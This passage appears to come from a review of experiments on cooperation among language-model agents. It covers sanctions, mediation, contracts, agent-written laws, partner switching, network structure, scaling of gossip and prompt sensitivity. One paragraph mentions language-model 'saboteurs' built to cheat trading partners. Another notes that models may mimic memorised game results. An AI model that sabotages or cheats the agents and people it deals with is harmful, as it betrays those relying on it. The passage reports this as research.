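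Peer sanctions, which let an agent give up 1 unit of utility to make another lose 3, had the worst result of all. Ng and Shen attribute this to second-order free-riding, in which agents leave punishment to others. But if nobody had punished, the market should have done about as well as with communication alone. It did 41% worse even in the first 50 rounds, when there were no scripted cheats. Agents probably wasted utility on sanctions, traded less because of them, or both.

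Mediation worked best because traders could not cheat once both had handed their exchange to a neutral program, which delivered both sides' goods. CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues (2026) on which Ng and Shen modelled part of their design, produced a similar result. It compares repeated play, reputation, contracts and mediation in four social dilemmas, using six families of models. Ng and Shen report that all the models defected when no mechanism was available, and that contracts and mediation sustained cooperation most effectively. Because CoopEval counts repeated play as a mechanism, its baseline presumably consists of single encounters. That may explain why models in other experiments, nearly all of which use repeated games, often cooperate without an added mechanism.

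Contracts did worse in the marketplace than in CoopEval. They penalized agents for breaking an agreement, but agents often rejected or ignored proposals, and trade fell to about a fifth of its level with communication alone.

Ng and Shen ran each version once, so small differences between versions are weak evidence. In a later test of mediation, utility rose by 14% when they replaced the scripted cheats with a first, ineffective version of language-model saboteurs. This increase is larger than the advantage of central fines or changeable links over communication alone.

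### Rules that agents write themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents design their own sanctions. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish per round to stay in the game. They could propose laws as short computer programs, preview the laws' effects and vote on them. Laws could limit catches, impose penalties, redistribute fish or expel a member. The eight models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Large 3.

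When fish were plentiful, the share of communities that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of tests. It is also unclear how much penalties contributed, because agents proposed catch limits far more often than any other kind of law, and those proposals were the most likely to pass. When the lake could not support all five agents, making laws hardly helped.

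Agents often proposed to expel someone but rarely agreed to do it. Bills whose preview named the agent who would have to leave made up 17% of proposals, and only 1.6% of them passed. In a controlled test with a fixed law, 8% of votes were in favour when the expulsion was immediate and the preview named the victim, compared with 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later round. These agents were deciding who should leave so that the rest could eat, which is different from excluding a defector. Still, models such as Nakamaru and Yokoyama's assume that members vote according to a candidate's record, and Rehm's result suggests that language models may also be influenced by how the ballot presents the decision.

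### Keeping, dropping and adding links

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) let agents change partners. Eight agents started with $1 each and played 16 rounds. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents, so the benefit was twice the cost, as in the experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis. After each round, an agent could keep or drop a randomly chosen neighbour, or add or skip a randomly chosen stranger, knowing what that agent had just done.

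The models were Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi-3. In some games all eight agents used the same model, and in others each model ran two agents. The table shows how often the agents cooperated on two of the three starting networks: a small-world network, in which most neighbours are also linked to each other, and a random network.

| Model | Same model, small-world | Same model, random | Mixed models, small-world | Mixed models, random |
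|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 86% | 97% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 76% | 44% | 81% |
| Phi-3 | 32% | 43% | 28% | 37% |

Cooperative groups gained links, while Gemma 3 agents, which cooperated little, lost them. However, losing links did not make defectors cooperate. Phi-3 agents cooperated slightly less in mixed groups than among themselves, even though the Mistral and Llama 3 agents around them could drop their links to them.

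No version of the experiment kept the links fixed, so the results cannot show whether switching partners raised cooperation. Mistral's agents cooperated so consistently that switching could hardly have raised their cooperation further.

Fardnia and colleagues suggest that random networks favour cooperation by letting agents interact more broadly. Another possible explanation is the number of neighbours, which in the mixed games initially averaged 6.25 in the small-world network but only 2.5 in the random one. Cooperating with 6.25 neighbours costs about 31 cents per round, so an agent whose neighbours all defect runs out of money after three rounds and then has to defect too. With 2.5 neighbours, it could keep cooperating for eight rounds.

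Ng and Shen's market gives slightly better evidence on changeable links, because the version with them can be compared with other versions of the same market. Agents in that version could cut links to cheats and request links to traders with good reputations. They ended with 12% more utility than agents who could only communicate, while agents who only saw reputation scores ended with 9% less. This suggests that reputations helped only when agents could use them to change partners, but again each figure comes from a single run.

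Fu and colleagues (2025), whose system RepuNet inspired that version, found a much larger effect. According to Ng and Shen, cooperation in public goods games rose from 19% to 85% when agents tracked reputations and could cut links to defectors. RepuNet combines reputation tracking with link cutting, so this figure does not separate their effects.

Partner selection had weaker effects in a controlled experiment in *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026). Twelve agents played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. The agents used GPT-4o-mini or a Llama, Qwen or Mistral model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After each round, agents rated the other members of their group. Well-rated agents were more likely to start the next groups, and they mostly chose members they rated highly. A population could exclude an agent whose ratings fell too low.

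The ratings correctly identified low contributors and reduced their chances of joining good groups, but these agents hardly increased their contributions afterwards. They adjusted their contributions much more when groups could talk beforehand. Among agents that also stated what they expected of one another, adding partner selection raised contributions significantly only for GPT-4o-mini.

The incentive to cooperate may have been weaker because fewer than 1% of agents were ever excluded. The prompts also gave each agent a randomly chosen tendency to cooperate, which may have discouraged it from changing. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about sorting agents than about changing their behavior. Sorting may still matter, since Muralidharan and colleagues, following Ye and Steinhardt (2026), ask whether a population, rather than a single agent, keeps behaving well as its members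 and connections change.

### Fixed networks

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with people for larger populations. It placed language-model agents on the networks of an earlier human experiment, a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each and a network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours. From each neighbour, a player earned 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. In the control version, the experimenters randomly reshuffled the links every round.

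Of nine downloadable models, a version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average on the lattice, so the researchers used it for the main tests. The table shows average cooperation.

| Network | People, fixed links | People, reshuffled links | Llama 4, fixed links | Llama 4, reshuffled links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 37% | 29% | 29% | 24% |
| Varied number of neighbours | 41% | 32% | 31% | 36% |

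Agents with fixed links cooperated slightly more than those with reshuffled links on the lattice but slightly less on the other network, so there was no general benefit from keeping the same neighbours among these agents. The reshuffling did not test partner choice, because agents could not choose their new neighbours.

Llama 4 reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later stability, but individual agents behaved differently from people. Their cooperation rates also varied less from one agent to another, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points on the fixed lattice, compared with 17 among people. This could limit what partner switching can achieve in populations of copies of one model because, in Russell and colleagues' proof, the gain from keeping a cooperative partner depends on the variance in cooperation rates.

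In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) made 50 agents differ by giving each a personality type in its prompt. All the agents used the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They cooperated most on a regular lattice and less as random links replaced local ones, much like the Q-learners of Son and colleagues. In games between pairs, agents with "feeling" personalities cooperated 76% of the time and those with "thinking" personalities 22%. On a network with hubs, changing the personalities of the best-connected agents, fewer than a tenth of the total, raised cooperation from 28% to 67%. As in Lim and Masuda's simulations of trust, a few hubs could decide the outcome for everyone, but here the experimenter set their behaviour through the prompt.

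### Larger populations

Most of these experiments involve fewer than 20 agents. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, studied what happens to sanctions as a population grows. They used more recent models than the other experiments did, including Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Agents decided whether to give part of their endowment to a partner, and they could sanction a partner only by refusing to give.

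When the main model was told that its partner had earlier kept a donation for itself, it always refused to give. The same report about someone else had no detectable effect. Five of the six model versions tested responded in the same direction, so these agents can sanction the right target, at least when doing so does not reduce their own payoff.

Wu and Xiao then built a small society with one scripted defector and used software to pass on reports of bad behaviour. With eight agents, reports led to ten refusals. With 64 agents, none of the 945 decisions involved a relevant report, so there were no refusals. The agents were as willing to sanction as those in the smaller group, but they didn't hear about the defector they were dealing with.

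Simulations with simple programmed agents show how this happens. If each victim tells four others, the share of decisions with a relevant report falls from 75% to about 1% as the population grows a hundredfold. A public record keeps that share near 93%. Gossip fails at a population size proportional to the number of agents each report reaches times how long they remember it. Lasting relationships avoid this problem. Programmed agents with a fixed number of permanent neighbours cooperated equally often in populations of 10 and 100,000.

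### Wording and familiar games

Small changes to a prompt can affect cooperation as much as the remedy under study. In the experiment by Fardnia and colleagues, agents cooperated 65% of the time with neutral instructions, 89% when told to maximise their own wealth, and 93% when told to maximise society's. Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order of the two actions in the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 58 percentage points. An instruction to reason step by step lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points, which agrees with what Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found for reasoning models. Most changes that left the information the same had no significant effect, but the exceptions are large enough to make any result from a single prompt doubtful.

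Results also depend on how the prompt presents information. In Wu and Xiao's experiments, the stated population size made no detectable difference when prompts gave only the number of complaints about a partner, but agents in larger populations sanctioned less when prompts also gave the percentage. Results can change over time as well. When one model had no information about its partner, its rate of giving rose from about 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name stayed the same.

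Models may also repeat published results instead of responding to the payoffs. Bin Tareaf tested this by changing the Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating was always the better choice. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting in the final round is common in the standard game, but there was no reason to do it in this one. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make their game harder to recognise.

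Memorisation is less likely to explain the cases where punishment failed. The best-known result of public goods experiments is that punishment raises contributions. A model that copied that result should have contributed more when it could punish, but the models that Bin Tareaf and Teo tested often contributed less.
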